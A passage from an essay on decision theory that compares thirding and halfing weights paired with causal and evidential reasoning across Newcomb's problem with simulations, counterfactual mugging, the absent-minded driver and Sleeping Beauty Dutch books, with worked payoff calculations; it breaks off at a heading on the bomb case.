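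For someone facing Omega, the presumption affects her beliefs far more than her choices. Suppose Omega normally fills the opaque box at random, but has a one-in-a-million chance of running a trillion simulations and following one picked at random. A thirder is 99.9999 percent sure that she is a simulation. She still takes both boxes when the transparent one holds $1,000, because each simulation has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being the one Omega follows. Taking both is also the best policy to choose in advance, because one-boxing adds $1 to the expected contents of the opaque box and gives up $1,000.

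Halfers can be presumptuous too. Suppose that tails brings a million wakings instead of two. A thirder who wakes is almost certain that the coin landed tails. A halfer still gives heads a probability of 1/2, but if she learns that this is the first waking, she becomes almost certain that it landed heads, with odds of a million to one. *The unpresumptuous philosopher*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from such a case that the charge of presumption can't favour halfing.

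Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, rejects both rules. On his hybrid model, Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes, and still gives it 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday. This avoids both kinds of near-certainty, but it appears to break the ordinary rule for updating beliefs. Another post, *Sleeping Beauty should remain pure*, objects that Bostrom fails to show that such a Beauty won't predictably lose money by gambling. She might do so because, on waking, she considers it twice as likely that it is Monday and the coin landed heads as that it is Monday and the coin landed tails. She would therefore accept a bet, valid only on Monday, that wins her $1 on heads and costs her $2 on tails. When she learns that it is Monday, she considers heads and tails equally likely, so the bet now has an expected value of −$0.50 and she would pay 50 cents to cancel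 it. Bostrom defends the model by arguing that learning the day changes the group of observers she should compare herself with. A causal agent who used the hybrid model would give herself the same 1/4 chance of being Omega's simulation as a halfer does, and would take both boxes when $400,000 is visible.

Halfers in particular face a problem of arbitrariness in choosing that comparison group, usually called the reference class. Neal calculates that Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 if she counts only her own wakings, 2/5 if she also counts the Prince's, and very nearly 1/3 if she counts every waking of every human being. To get 1/2, a halfer therefore needs a reason to count only Beauty's wakings. Under thirding, the size of the reference class cancels out, provided that it includes everyone who could be having her experience.

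Betting results don't clearly favor thirding over halfing. Suppose that at every waking someone offers Beauty a bet that wins $2 on tails and loses $3 on heads. She expects to lose 50 cents if her credence in heads is 1/2, and to gain 33 cents if it is 1/3. Accepting every time makes money in the long run, because she collects twice on tails. An evidential halfer also accepts, since she expects to bet the same way at both wakings and so compares a half chance of winning $4 with a half chance of losing $3. Armstrong argues that such bets, like appeals to long-run frequencies, can't decide between the rules. Thirding is right if one counts the wakings at which Beauty guesses correctly, and halfing is right if one counts the experiments. The bets also assume that each copy cares about what the others win. He concludes that probability is the wrong tool for these problems and tries to find the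 right decisions without it.

The Monday argument and the problems with reference classes are independent reasons to prefer thirding when the copies differ at least slightly, but they fall well short of a proof.

### Why 50 percent?

Critics of the simulation argument often ask why the person should give herself a 50 percent chance of being the simulation, rather than 1 or 99 percent. The usual answer is that there is one original and one simulation. But Newcomb's problem doesn't specify how many simulations Omega runs, and the person can't find out. Omega might run a thousand and consult only one.

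An idle simulation is a copy whose choice affects no payoff. Suppose that, on tails, the 75-percent-accurate Omega runs n idle simulations in addition to the one whose choice it follows. With $1,000 in the transparent box, the causal advantage of one-boxing is $998,000 ÷ (n + 3) under thirding and ($500,000 − $500 × (n + 3)) ÷ (n + 2) under halfing.

| Idle simulations on tails | Advantage of one-boxing, thirding | Advantage of one-boxing, halfing |
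|---|---|---|
| 0 | $332,667 | $249,250 |
| 98 | $9,881 | $4,495 |
| 997 | $998 | $0 |
| 1,998 | $499 | −$250 |

With more than 997 idle copies, a causal halfer takes both boxes. The idle copies reduce the weight of the simulation that Omega follows, but not the weight of the original in the heads world, who is alone there and would gain $1,000 by taking both. The best policy in advance is still to take one box, since the idle copies don't change the payoffs.

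A causal thirder never switches. Adding idle copies lowers the probability that she is the simulation Omega follows and the probability that she is the original by the same proportion. If she is an idle copy, her choice gains and loses nothing. More copies therefore shrink the expected value of her choice without changing its sign.

Idle copies can also switch a causal halfer from two-boxing to one-boxing. With $400,000 in the transparent box and no idle copies, she takes both boxes. If Omega runs one idle copy on heads, each world contains two copies, so halfing agrees with thirding and she one-boxes with an expected advantage of $50,000. An evidential halfer can ignore idle copies because they don't change the probability of any world, but three idle copies on heads would be enough to make an evidential thirder take both boxes at $400,000. The arbitrariness objection therefore succeeds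 against causal halfing and evidential thirding, but not against causal thirding or evidential halfing.

An example from an online discussion applies the test to counterfactual mugging, in which Omega asks a person for $100 if a coin lands tails and pays her $10,000 if it lands heads, provided she would have given the $100 on tails. In this version, Omega predicts her choice without creating a conscious simulation. Her friend Bill has promised that if the coin lands heads, he will simulate her and make the simulation believe that Omega is asking it for money. Bill has no money, and nothing he does affects Omega. The question is whether she should pay because of Bill's promise.

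A causal reasoner should not pay. When she hears the request, she is either the original, if the coin landed tails, or Bill's simulation, if it landed heads. Each world contains one copy, so thirding and halfing both give these possibilities equal weight. Paying costs $100 if she is the original and changes nothing if she is the simulation, so its expected value is −$50. If Bill ran nine simulations, the expected value would be −$10 under thirding and still −$50 under halfing, so she would refuse under either rule.

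An evidential reasoner changes her mind because of Bill. Without him, she would know that the coin had landed tails and would refuse to pay. With him, the coin may have landed heads, in which case her paying is excellent evidence that Omega predicted it and gave $10,000 to the original. With equal weights, paying is worth $4,950, just as it was when Omega ran the simulation itself. Paying is also the best policy in advance, but it already was before Bill made his promise. Even one useless copy is enough to take away her certainty about the coin, so the size of the weights isn't the problem here.

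### Simulations that do affect the prediction

For a causal thirder, then, the number of idle copies doesn't matter. She may still be unsure about the simulations that Omega uses.

She may not know how likely Omega is to simulate her. With $1,000 in the transparent box, a causal thirder needs only a 1/1000 chance of simulation to one-box, as calculated earlier, so a rough guess is enough. With $400,000 there, the chance must be above 0.4 (or 0.571 for a causal halfer), so she needs a more careful estimate, which she can get from Omega's record. If Omega fills the box at random whenever it runs no simulation, an accuracy above 70 percent means it simulates people more than 40 percent of the time. Her uncertainty about this chance is no more arbitrary than uncertainty about whether a coin is biased.

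It also makes no difference to her if Omega runs ten simulations and follows one of them at random. She is more likely to be a simulation, but each simulation has only a tenth of the influence.

The number of simulations matters when Omega combines their choices by a rule such as majority vote. Neal considers an Omega that runs three simulations and goes with the majority. There are four copies of the person, so she has a 1/4 chance of being the original whatever rule Omega uses. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two disagree. Crediting each simulation with the whole million would count the money three times. If she expects every copy to one-box, no single simulation can change the outcome, so she might as well take both boxes in case she is the original. One-boxing every time is therefore not ratifiable.

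Neal supposes that the copies can randomise and that each expects the others to use the same probability. He finds that one-boxing with probability 0.99983 is ratifiable and is also the best policy to choose in advance. It earns an average of $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always one-boxing. Always two-boxing leaves the original with $1,000, but it is also ratifiable, because if one simulation one-boxed, the other two would outvote it.

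The same calculation works for other ways of combining three simulations. With $1,000 in the transparent box, one-boxing is better if a given simulation's choice has more than a 1/3000 chance of deciding the outcome. In the table, p is the probability that each of the other copies one-boxes.

| Omega fills the box if | Chance that one simulation's choice decides | Ratifiable probabilities of one-boxing |
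|---|---|---|
| One simulation, picked at random, one-boxes | 1/3 | 1 |
| At least two one-box | 2p(1 − p) | 0, 0.00017 and 0.99983 |
| All three one-box | p² | 0, 0.018 and 1 |
| At least one one-boxes | (1 − p)² | 0.982 |

This part of the arbitrariness objection still holds. The person can know that there are exactly three simulations and how much weight each gets, without knowing which policies are ratifiable. Her ignorance costs her little money if she already expects her copies to one-box nearly every time, since under all four arrangements the best policy earns at most about $12 more than always one-boxing. It costs her much more if she expects them to two-box, because she should then one-box under two of the arrangements but has no reason to under the other two. She can't learn which arrangement she faces from Omega's record with people who don't randomise, because Omega predicts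 those people correctly every time under all four.

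## Counting the same payoff more than once

Crediting each of several simulations with the whole prize can make a losing game look profitable. A commenter on an online forum used this mistake to build a counterexample to weighting by simulations. The counterexample is a version of counterfactual mugging with slightly worse terms. Omega tosses a fair coin and asks a person for $101 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays her $100, provided it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Omega predicts this by running two simulations of her and telling both that the coin landed tails.

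Someone who hears the request is either the original, if the coin landed tails, or one of the two simulations, if it landed heads. Thirding gives each of these possibilities a weight of 1/3, so she is a simulation with probability 2/3. If she takes paying to be worth $100 when she is a simulation, and to cost $101 when she is the original, the total is

2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33,

and she pays. But someone who always pays loses $101 in half the games and wins $100 in the other half:

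0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $101 = −$0.50.

Over a thousand games, she should expect to lose about $500, even though each time she is asked, she calculates that paying is worth $33.

She has counted the single prize in full for each simulation. The expected number of copies who hear the request is 1.5, and multiplying $33 by 1.5 gives $49.50, which would be the average profit if the prize were $200. The error grows with the number of simulations. With ten of them, the same reasoning would lead her to accept an even chance of winning $100 or losing $999, an average loss of $449.50 per game.

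An evidential thirder makes this mistake. She assumes all her copies choose alike, so paying always goes with winning the prize, and she also gives the heads world extra weight because it contains two copies. An evidential halfer gives the two worlds equal weight, calculates an expected payoff of −$0.50, and refuses to pay.

In the forum discussion, the defender of the weighting replied that two simulations can't each have the power, alone, to make Omega pay, so a person would have to pay twice in simulation for the original to win once. Whether this is right depends on how Omega gets one prediction from two simulations, which the example doesn't specify.

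### How Omega combines the simulations

Let p be the probability that each copy pays, and suppose for now that the copies randomise independently. A causal thirder asks how much her own payment changes the original's chance of winning, holding fixed what she expects the other copies to do.

Suppose first that Omega picks one simulation at random and follows it. Each simulation then has only a half chance of deciding whether the original gets the prize, so paying is worth

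2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $101 = −$0.33.

She refuses no matter what she expects the others to do, and refusing is also the best policy to choose in advance. The defender's reply works well here because each simulation gets credit for half the prize.

It works less well if Omega pays the prize only when both simulations pay. A simulation's payment then makes a difference with probability p, which is the chance that the other simulation pays too. The value of paying is

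2/3 × $100p − 1/3 × $101 = ($200p − $101)/3.

A causal thirder refuses if she expects her copies to refuse. If she expects them to pay, the formula gives +$33, the same sum as in the counterexample, so she pays. Both policies are therefore ratifiable. If she pays with probability p, the average payoff per game is ½(100p² − 101p) dollars, so always refusing is best, at $0, while always paying loses 50 cents.

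When both simulations pay, neither is making a causal mistake, because each is right that the original would lose the whole $100 if she alone refused. Similarly, if two people each hold one of the two keys to a safe, each can truthfully say that nobody gets the contents without her, but that doesn't double the contents. The loss can be much larger than 50 cents. If Omega asked for $199, always paying would still be ratifiable, and it would lose $49.50 per game. To avoid this, a causal thirder has to compare the average payoffs of the ratifiable policies, which she could have done before the coin toss.

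Now suppose one payment is enough. A simulation's payment matters only if the other simulation refuses, so the expected value of paying is ($99 − $200p)/3. This is positive when nobody else is expected to pay, negative when everybody is, and zero when p = 0.495. Paying with probability 0.495 is therefore the only ratifiable policy, and it is also the best policy to choose in advance. The original hands over $101 in 49.5 percent of the tails games and receives $100 in about 74.5 percent of the heads games, because either of two simulations can pay. She earns an average of $12.25 per game, even though the game seemed to be a bad deal.

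| Omega pays the prize if | Average payoff per game, in dollars | Ratifiable values of p | Best p in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulation, picked at random, pays | −0.5p | 0 | 0 |
| Both pay | ½(100p² − 101p) | 0, 0.505 and 1 | 0 |
| At least one pays | ½(99p − 100p²) | 0.495 | 0.495 |

Cooper and colleagues prove that the best policy is always ratifiable for a causal thirder in games like these, where the copies randomise independently. When both payments are needed, however, the worst available policy is also ratifiable. That policy is to pay with probability 0.505, and it loses $12.75 per game.

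The other ways of weighting do worse when one payment is enough. An evidential thirder counts the prize twice and pays with probability 0.7475, which earns $9.06. A causal halfer undercounts the prize because she gives the two simulations a combined weight of only 1/2. Paying is therefore worth at most ½ × $100 − ½ × $101 = −$0.50 to her, so she refuses and earns nothing.

The $12.25 depends on the copies randomising independently. If Omega's simulations are exact enough to include the coin in her pocket, both simulated coins land the same way. The second simulation then adds no extra chance to win, the average payoff goes back to −0.5p, and she should refuse. But a causal thirder who expects all her copies to refuse still calculates that paying, as a single deviation, is worth $33. The best policy is therefore not ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues assume independent randomising throughout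 their work on this kind of problem and show that their results need it.

### The absent-minded driver

The commenter who proposed the $101 game thought weighting by copies would also fail in an older problem, the absent-minded driver, unless the driver could treat his copy at the other intersection as a robot with a fixed chance of turning. A causal reasoner treats the copy in almost exactly this way.

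Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced the problem in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A man in a bar plans his drive home on the highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and passing both means a night at a motel (payoff 1). The two intersections look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another, so he is in effect two copies of himself, separated by time.

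If the driver can't choose at random, he must exit either at every intersection, for a payoff of 0, or at none, for a payoff of 1, so in the bar he plans to keep driving. When he reaches an intersection, he reasons that a driver with this plan is equally likely to be at either one. Exiting is therefore worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, and he wants to change the plan. But if he plans to exit at every intersection, he can only be at the first one, where he should drive on, so neither policy is ratifiable.

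Tossing a coin at each intersection helps, since it pays 1.25 on average. More generally, if he continues with probability p, his average payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

At an intersection, though, he may want to revise this plan too. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the second intersection two thirds as often as the first, so thirding gives him a 3/5 chance of being at the first. If he assumes that whatever policy he now chooses will also apply at any later intersection, continuing with probability 1/3 looks best. But under that policy, his chance of being at the first intersection is 3/4, which makes 1/2 look best. Repeating the calculation takes him to 5/12, then 11/24, and eventually to 4/9, the only policy he would not want to revise. It earns 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than his original plan earns.

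The double counting is easiest to see if we separate the effects of a slightly higher p at the two intersections. At the first, driving on is worth 4 − 3p and exiting is worth nothing, so raising p increases the driver's expected payoff at a rate of 4 − 3p. At the second, driving on lowers his payoff by 3, because he gets the motel instead of his home. He reaches the second intersection only with probability p, so raising p there reduces his expected payoff at a rate of 3p. The gain and the loss balance when 4 − 3p = 3p, which gives p = 2/3.

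The evidential thirder counts the loss at the second intersection twice, once when he imagines being at the first intersection, because his policy will also govern the second, and again when he imagines being at the second. He therefore solves 4 − 3p = 6p, gets p = 4/9, and exits too often.

A causal thirder counts each effect once. When he considers exiting, he holds fixed what he would do at the other intersection. If he expects to continue there with probability 2/3, the two acts come out as follows:

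- Exiting is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

He has no reason to deviate. With any smaller p he would prefer to continue, and with any larger p he would prefer to exit, so the best plan he could make at the bar is the only ratifiable one.

In the discussion of Wei Dai's forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, one commenter used a different evidential calculation. The driver's belief about where he is depends on p, so the commenter let it change with the policy under consideration. The expected payoff at an intersection is then (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest when p is about 0.53, still too low. The commenter explained that this quantity is right for settling bets offered at every intersection but wrong to maximise, because a journey past both intersections involves two decisions but only one payoff.

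Another commenter suggested counting the payoff at only one place. Counting at the first intersection gives 1 × (4p − 3p²), since the driver always reaches it. Counting at the second gives p × (4 − 3p), which is the same. Counting at the second works only because the first exit pays nothing. If that exit paid 1, counting at the second intersection would leave out the payoff from every journey that ended at the first.

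Halfing with evidential choice avoids the trouble without any such adjustment. The driver keeps the probability each route had when he was in the bar and divides it between the intersections on that route. Adding the shares back together gives 4p − 3p² again, so he still prefers p = 2/3. One of Dai's commenters got 0.577 from halfing, but only by combining a halfer's belief about which intersection he is at with the ordinary chance of continuing from it. A consistent halfer who learned that he was at the first intersection would think he was more likely than usual to exit there, just as a halfer who learns it is Monday becomes more confident of heads.

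| Pairing | Probability of continuing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Causal thirding | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Evidential halfing | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Causal halfing | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| Evidential thirding | 0.444 | 1.185 |

### Does the driver face a paradox?

Piccione and Rubinstein thought the example exposed a conflict between two reasonable principles. A person who has chosen the best plan shouldn't need to reconsider it unless he gets new information or his preferences change, and the driver knew all along that he would reach an intersection. A person should also maximise his expected payoff given what he believes at the time, which the driver seems unable to do while keeping to his plan.

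Piccione and Rubinstein also described a possible solution, the modified multiself approach. The driver at each intersection treats his "twin-self" at the other as someone whose behaviour he can't change, and calculates by thirding. This is causal thirding in economists' language, and it supports the plan made in the bar. They declined to endorse it, because the driver might reasonably assume instead that he would adopt the same rule at the next intersection as he does now, which leads to 4/9. They found both assumptions intuitive but thought neither was valid in every case.

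Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there was no paradox or inconsistency. A driver at one intersection can decide what to do only there, "and not at the other intersection", though he knows he would reason the same way at the other. He can coordinate his two choices only while he is still in the bar. In their view, the argument for 4/9 wrongly assumes that the driver can control from one intersection what he does at the other.

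*The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) answers the point about new information by arguing that absent-mindedness can change probabilities even when a person learns nothing new. The passenger rides in a car that exits at each intersection with probability 1/2, so before the journey, the chance that it will take the first exit is 1/2. When he notices that he is at an intersection, he might be at the first and about to exit, at the first and about to continue, or at the second. Thirding makes these three possibilities equally likely, so his probability that the car takes the first exit falls to 1/3. He makes no choices, so faulty planning can't explain the change. Sleeping Beauty undergoes the same change when she wakes, though a halfer would deny that it happens.

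In their response, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein directed the complaint about special powers back at their critics, asking what "mysterious psychic process" lets a driver believe that changing his action now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. This is the old dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. Aumann, Hart and Perry are right that the act at one intersection doesn't cause the act at the other, and Piccione and Rubinstein are right that the two acts are correlated. But the correlation leads to 4/9 when combined with thirding, not by itself, since an evidential halfer accepts it and still continues with probability 2/3.

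Piccione and Rubinstein also proposed a test in which a computer program works out the rational policy at each intersection, and the driver can run it or replace it with one that uses a different fixed probability from then on. Suppose the original program continues with probability 2/3 and the replacement with probability 1/3. A driver who expects to have run the original at any earlier intersection values running it at 1.6 and replacing it at 1.8. He would replace it, and he now has a causal reason to, because the replacement will control the next intersection. Only a program that continues with probability 4/9 gives him no reason to switch to any replacement.

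However, the test changes the problem. A replacement program stays in place after the driver has forgotten about it, so it acts as a crude form of memory. If he installed the replacement at random a quarter of the time, he would average 1.375, more than the 4/3 he could get without that option. The plan he made at the bar is therefore no longer the best one available, and his wanting to depart from it does not count against causal thirding. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves say it would be easy to find a different test that 4/9 fails.

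Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern raised a puzzle about what the game is worth. In the bar, the driver with the best plan values the journey at 4/3. At an intersection, a thirder values it at 1.6, so he would reject an offer of 4/3 to stop playing. Yet in the bar he would have called that offer fair, and he already knew he was certain to reach an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein report that Grove and Halpern found the two values agree under the halfing rule. The thirder's higher value does him no harm here, because he averages 4/3 whether he always rejects the offer or always accepts it. It would harm him if he treated the 1.6 as money he could expect to receive.

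Most of the economists who responded reached the plan from the bar, but for different reasons. Itzhak Gilboa modelled the driver as two separate agents, either of whom might act first. If both use the same policy, they continue with probability 2/3. Gilboa's game also has a solution in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, because half the time the one who continues goes first. An actual driver can't achieve that, because he can't tell himself at the first intersection which role to play. Exact copies of a person facing Omega are in the same position, so a causal reasoner should consider only policies that all her copies could share.

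The approach that Aumann, Hart and Perry favour is also workable for games with several forgetful players. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extended it to these games in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, and proved that every finite one has at least one equilibrium under this approach. Their result doesn't show that a single driver must reason this way.

### Which pairings avoid a sure loss

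A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair individually but that together lose her money whatever happens. Many philosophers take vulnerability to a Dutch book as a sign that something is wrong with a person's beliefs or with how she acts on them.

Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that halfers face a similar problem. Put in terms of Sleeping Beauty, suppose someone offers her a bet at every waking that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A halfer who considers only the bet in front of her expects to gain 5 cents, so she accepts. But she loses twice on tails, so on average she loses 45 cents. Adding a bet on Sunday can make the loss certain. Christopher Hitchcock published an argument of this kind in 2004, and in 2010 R. A. Briggs examined how it depends on the decision theory that Beauty uses.

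Briggs concluded that causal thirders and evidential halfers avoid these Dutch books, while causal halfers and evidential thirders don't. Two sets of bets illustrate the result. In both, Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday, so she considers an even-odds bet fair.

| | Against a causal halfer | Against an evidential thirder |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | Wins $15 on tails, loses $15 on heads | Wins $15 on heads, loses $15 on tails |
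| Bet at each waking | Wins $10 on heads, loses $10 on tails | Wins $5 on tails, loses $20 on heads |
| Total on heads | −$15 + $10 = −$5 | $15 − $20 = −$5 |
| Total on tails | $15 − 2 × $10 = −$5 | −$15 + 2 × $5 = −$5 |

The causal halfer considers the waking bet fair because she gives heads a probability of 1/2 and ignores the bet she makes at the other waking, and so gives the tails world too little weight. The evidential thirder gives it too much weight because she assigns tails a probability of 2/3 and also expects to win $5 twice. She therefore values her bet at 2/3 × $10 − 1/3 × $20 = $0.

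A causal thirder and an evidential halfer both reject the two waking bets. The thirder values each bet at −$3.33, and the halfer values each at −$5. Both count the second waking once, the thirder by giving tails a higher probability and the halfer by doubling the money at stake on tails.

The argument therefore gives causal decision theorists a reason to be thirders and evidential decision theorists a reason to be halfers, but no reason to prefer either combination of views. A philosopher who already rejects thirding can take it as a reason to give up causal decision theory.

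The evidential thirder's error can also arise when nobody's memory is erased. *EDT with updating double counts*, a forum post, gives the example of a person who assigns a mathematical statement a probability of 50 percent and checks it on a calculator that is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the calculator says the statement is true, she should be willing to bet on it at 99 percent, or odds of 99 to 1. But suppose she thinks many people just like her are checking the same statement on their own calculators, and she cares about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 99 percent of them see "true" and make the same bet, and if it is false, only 1 percent do. An evidential reasoner who has already updated to 99 to 1 then multiplies by 99 again, for the larger number of winning bets, and becomes willing to bet at 9,801 to 1, or about 99.99 percent. She has counted the calculator's answer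 twice, once in her belief and once in the number of people she thinks she is betting for.

A comment on the post cites an argument by Conitzer that an evidential halfer, too, can be Dutch-booked by bets offered at different times. The commenter takes this as a reason for evidential reasoners not to update on their observations at all. If the argument works, evidential halfers avoid a Dutch book on the standard Sleeping Beauty bets but not on every variation of them.

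In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer treats Dutch books as one case of a broader method, which is to work out what a belief would lead Beauty to do and then ask whether that action is reasonable. The $101 game and the driver are both examples. A bad result in either one always has at least two possible causes, which weakens them as tests of belief. When an evidential thirder pays Omega $101, we can't tell from the example whether she should have changed her weights or her decision theory.

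### Sharing out the responsibility

There is a third thing she could change, which is how much of the prize she credits to each copy. Armstrong points out that Beauty's choices depend on how much responsibility she takes for a decision that her copies make jointly, as well as on her weights and her decision theory. The $101 game shows how one can make up for another. Suppose that the two simulations always act alike, and consider the highest price at which a person would agree to pay for the $100 prize:

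| | Each simulation takes credit for the whole prize | Each simulation takes credit for half |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding | $200 | $100 |
| Halfing | $100 | $50 |

The correct limit is $100, since each of the two worlds has a probability of 1/2. A thirder reaches this limit if she divides the credit, and a halfer reaches it if she doesn't.

Dividing the credit is easy to justify when Omega picks a simulation at random, because each one then has half the influence. It is harder to justify when Omega requires both simulations to pay. A simulation who expects the other to pay believes that if she refuses, the original will lose the full $100. If she refuses anyway because she counts only $50 of that loss as hers, she is ignoring what she thinks her act would cause. A causal theorist won't accept that, even though it saves her money.

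Dividing the credit doesn't help the absent-minded driver either. Every route that pays anything reaches both intersections, so splitting the payoffs halves them all and doesn't change his choice. Dividing responsibility differently can reliably make up for a change in weights only if the number of copies doesn't depend on what they choose.

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory does not use self-locating probabilities. It uses only the ordinary probability of each world, Beauty's preferences, and the fact that her copies' decisions are linked. In the $101 game, a person who cares about the original's money would compare everyone paying with everyone refusing. She would find that paying loses $0.50 on average and refuse, without having to choose between probabilities of 1/2 and 2/3.

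He derives this from three principles. The first is that a person can commit herself to a future decision, unless her later self has different preferences or has forgotten the commitment. The second is that how a situation came about shouldn't matter if the people in it, their choices and the consequences are the same. The third is that people should make the same decisions in two situations if both have the same possible combinations of linked choices, with the same outcomes for each person.

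His main example is a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, which Beauty may buy every time she wakes. Let x be the price in pounds. If she cares about the total that all her copies make, buying is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should buy at any price below 67 pence. If she cares about the average her copies make, it is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x, and her limit is 50 pence. The first Beauty bets as a thirder would and the second as a halfer would, but they may agree completely about the coin. They differ in what they want.

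The Dutch books also depend on Beauty's preferences. Her loss of $5 is a sure loss only if the Beauty who bets on Sunday and the Beauties who bet on Monday and Tuesday all count their gains and losses toward one total. Armstrong points out that Hitchcock and Briggs leave this kind of assumption unstated.

A causal theorist can object that linking the copies' decisions assumes evidential decision theory. Armstrong admits that his theory resembles evidential decision theory but says it has different foundations. He argues that people would want their future copies to reason this way, whatever they think of the reasoning themselves, and that causal agents could regard it as a deal that benefits them all. He also extends the theory to people who aren't exact copies, using what he calls a self-confirming linking, which is a belief about how two people's decisions are related that comes true if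 both hold it. Suppose that each Beauty has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to pay 5 pence extra for it. They can still rely on making the same decision at any price below 67 pence or above 72 pence, because believing that they will leads both to buy in the first case and to refuse in the second. Between those prices the belief isn't self-confirming, and each has to decide without it.

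## Choices made after seeing what was predicted

In the versions of Newcomb's problem so far, the person chooses without seeing what Omega predicted. The original person faces the same closed box whatever her policy is, so her policy doesn't affect the chance that she is the simulation. When the prediction is visible, her policy can affect that chance. If Omega puts money in a box only for people who would leave a second box behind, someone who would take both sees the money only if she is in Omega's simulation.

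Thirding handles this by counting only the copies who see the same thing. Given what she sees, the weight of a decision point s is

w(s) = (expected number of copies at s who see it) ÷ (expected number of copies anywhere who see it).

Both numbers depend on what she would do. The absent-minded driver's weights similarly depended on his policy, since a driver who always exits can only be at the first intersection.

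### Transparent boxes

Suppose both of Omega's boxes are transparent. Omega first simulates the person seeing $1,000,000 in the large box. If the simulation takes only that box, Omega fills the real one; otherwise it leaves it empty. The original then sees whether the large box is full and chooses.

Without the simulation, she should take both boxes according to both CDT and EDT, because once she can see the money, her choice is no evidence about whether it is there. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that this is the rational choice, since it guarantees her $1,000 more than taking one box, although most people who take both leave with only $1,000.

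Let p be the probability that she takes only the large box when she sees it full, and suppose that she takes both when it is empty. With probability p, the original finds the large box full. She then gets $1,000,000, plus another $1,000 if she takes both boxes after all. With probability 1 − p, she finds it empty and gets $1,000. Her average payoff is

p × ($1,000,000 + $1,000(1 − p)) + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p²).

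This rises steadily from $1,000 at p = 0 to $1,000,000 at p = 1, so always taking one box is the best policy to choose in advance.

Now suppose that she is looking at a full box. The simulation always sees one and the original sees one with probability p, so her credence in being the simulation is 1/(1 + p). If she is the simulation, taking one box gains the original $1,000,000 − $1,000p. If she is the original, it costs her $1,000. The causal advantage of taking one box is therefore

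($1,000,000 − $2,000p) ÷ (1 + p).

| Chance that she takes one box on seeing it full | Credence in being the simulation | Advantage of taking one box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | $666,000 |
| 1 | 1/2 | $499,000 |

Taking one box has a positive advantage for every p, so it is the only ratifiable policy, even when the agent can see the money. She doesn't need to know her own policy to conclude this, because her credence that she is the simulation is always at least one half.

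An agent who sees a full box and intends to take both boxes has a reason to change her mind. If she is right about her intentions, the original never sees a full box, so she must be the simulation and should take only one. She might object that she can see the money and could be the original, whatever she intends to do. Cooper and colleagues call a theory of self-locating belief "fanciful" if it gives credence to situations that the agent's own policy rules out, and they prove that theirs never does. Even under a fanciful theory, she would have to be more than 99.9 percent sure that she was the original to justify taking both boxes.

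The case of an empty box is simpler for most people. Omega never shows the simulation an empty box, so anyone who sees one is the original and should take both boxes. The exception is a person who always takes one box on seeing it full. No copy of her ever sees an empty box, so the formula for the weights becomes zero divided by zero. Cooper and colleagues let the agent divide her credence arbitrarily in such cases. Her response to an empty box therefore makes no difference to the value of her policy, but the weights don't determine what she should do if she somehow sees one. If Omega makes even very rare mistakes, the weights are defined, and she should take both boxes.

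### What Omega shows the simulation

These verdicts depend on what Omega shows the simulation. Suppose Omega shows her an empty large box instead, and fills the real one if the simulation takes only the empty box. Now only the original can see a full box, so anyone who sees one should take both boxes. Anyone who sees an empty box should take it alone and leave the $1,000, absurd as this looks. If that is her policy, the original always finds the box full, so she can infer from an empty box that she is the simulation.

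In a third arrangement, Omega runs two simulations, shows a full box to one and an empty box to the other, and fills the real box only if both take one box.

| What Omega shows in simulation | Best choice on seeing a full box | Best choice on seeing an empty box | Payoff of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full box | One box | Both | $1,000,000 |
| An empty box | Both | One box | $1,001,000 |
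| One of each | One box | One box | $1,000,000 |

Under the third arrangement, before she looks, a person who always takes one box has a 2/3 chance of being a simulation. Seeing a full box lowers this to 1/2, because it rules out one of the two simulations. Seeing an empty box raises it to 1.

Always taking both boxes is also ratifiable under the third arrangement, although it earns only $1,000. If each simulation expects the other to take both boxes, neither can get the box filled on her own. When an agent might see several things, Cooper and colleagues test her response to each one separately, holding her other responses fixed. This test doesn't account for what she would gain by changing two responses together.

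Omega could also toss a coin to decide which box to show first, and run a second simulation only if the first one's choice contradicts the box it was shown. For a person who always takes one box, Omega runs one simulation if it shows the full box first and two if it shows the empty box first. Before she looks, thirding gives her a 3/5 chance of being a simulation and halfing gives her 7/12. If she sees a full box, both rules give 1/2, because exactly one simulation and the original see a full box however the coin lands.

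A person may not know which arrangement she faces. Suppose she has narrowed it down to the first two, in which the simulation is shown either a full box or an empty one. If she gives each at least a 0.2 percent chance, she should take one box whatever she sees. This costs her at most $1,000, while taking both might cost the original nearly $1 million.

### Bomb

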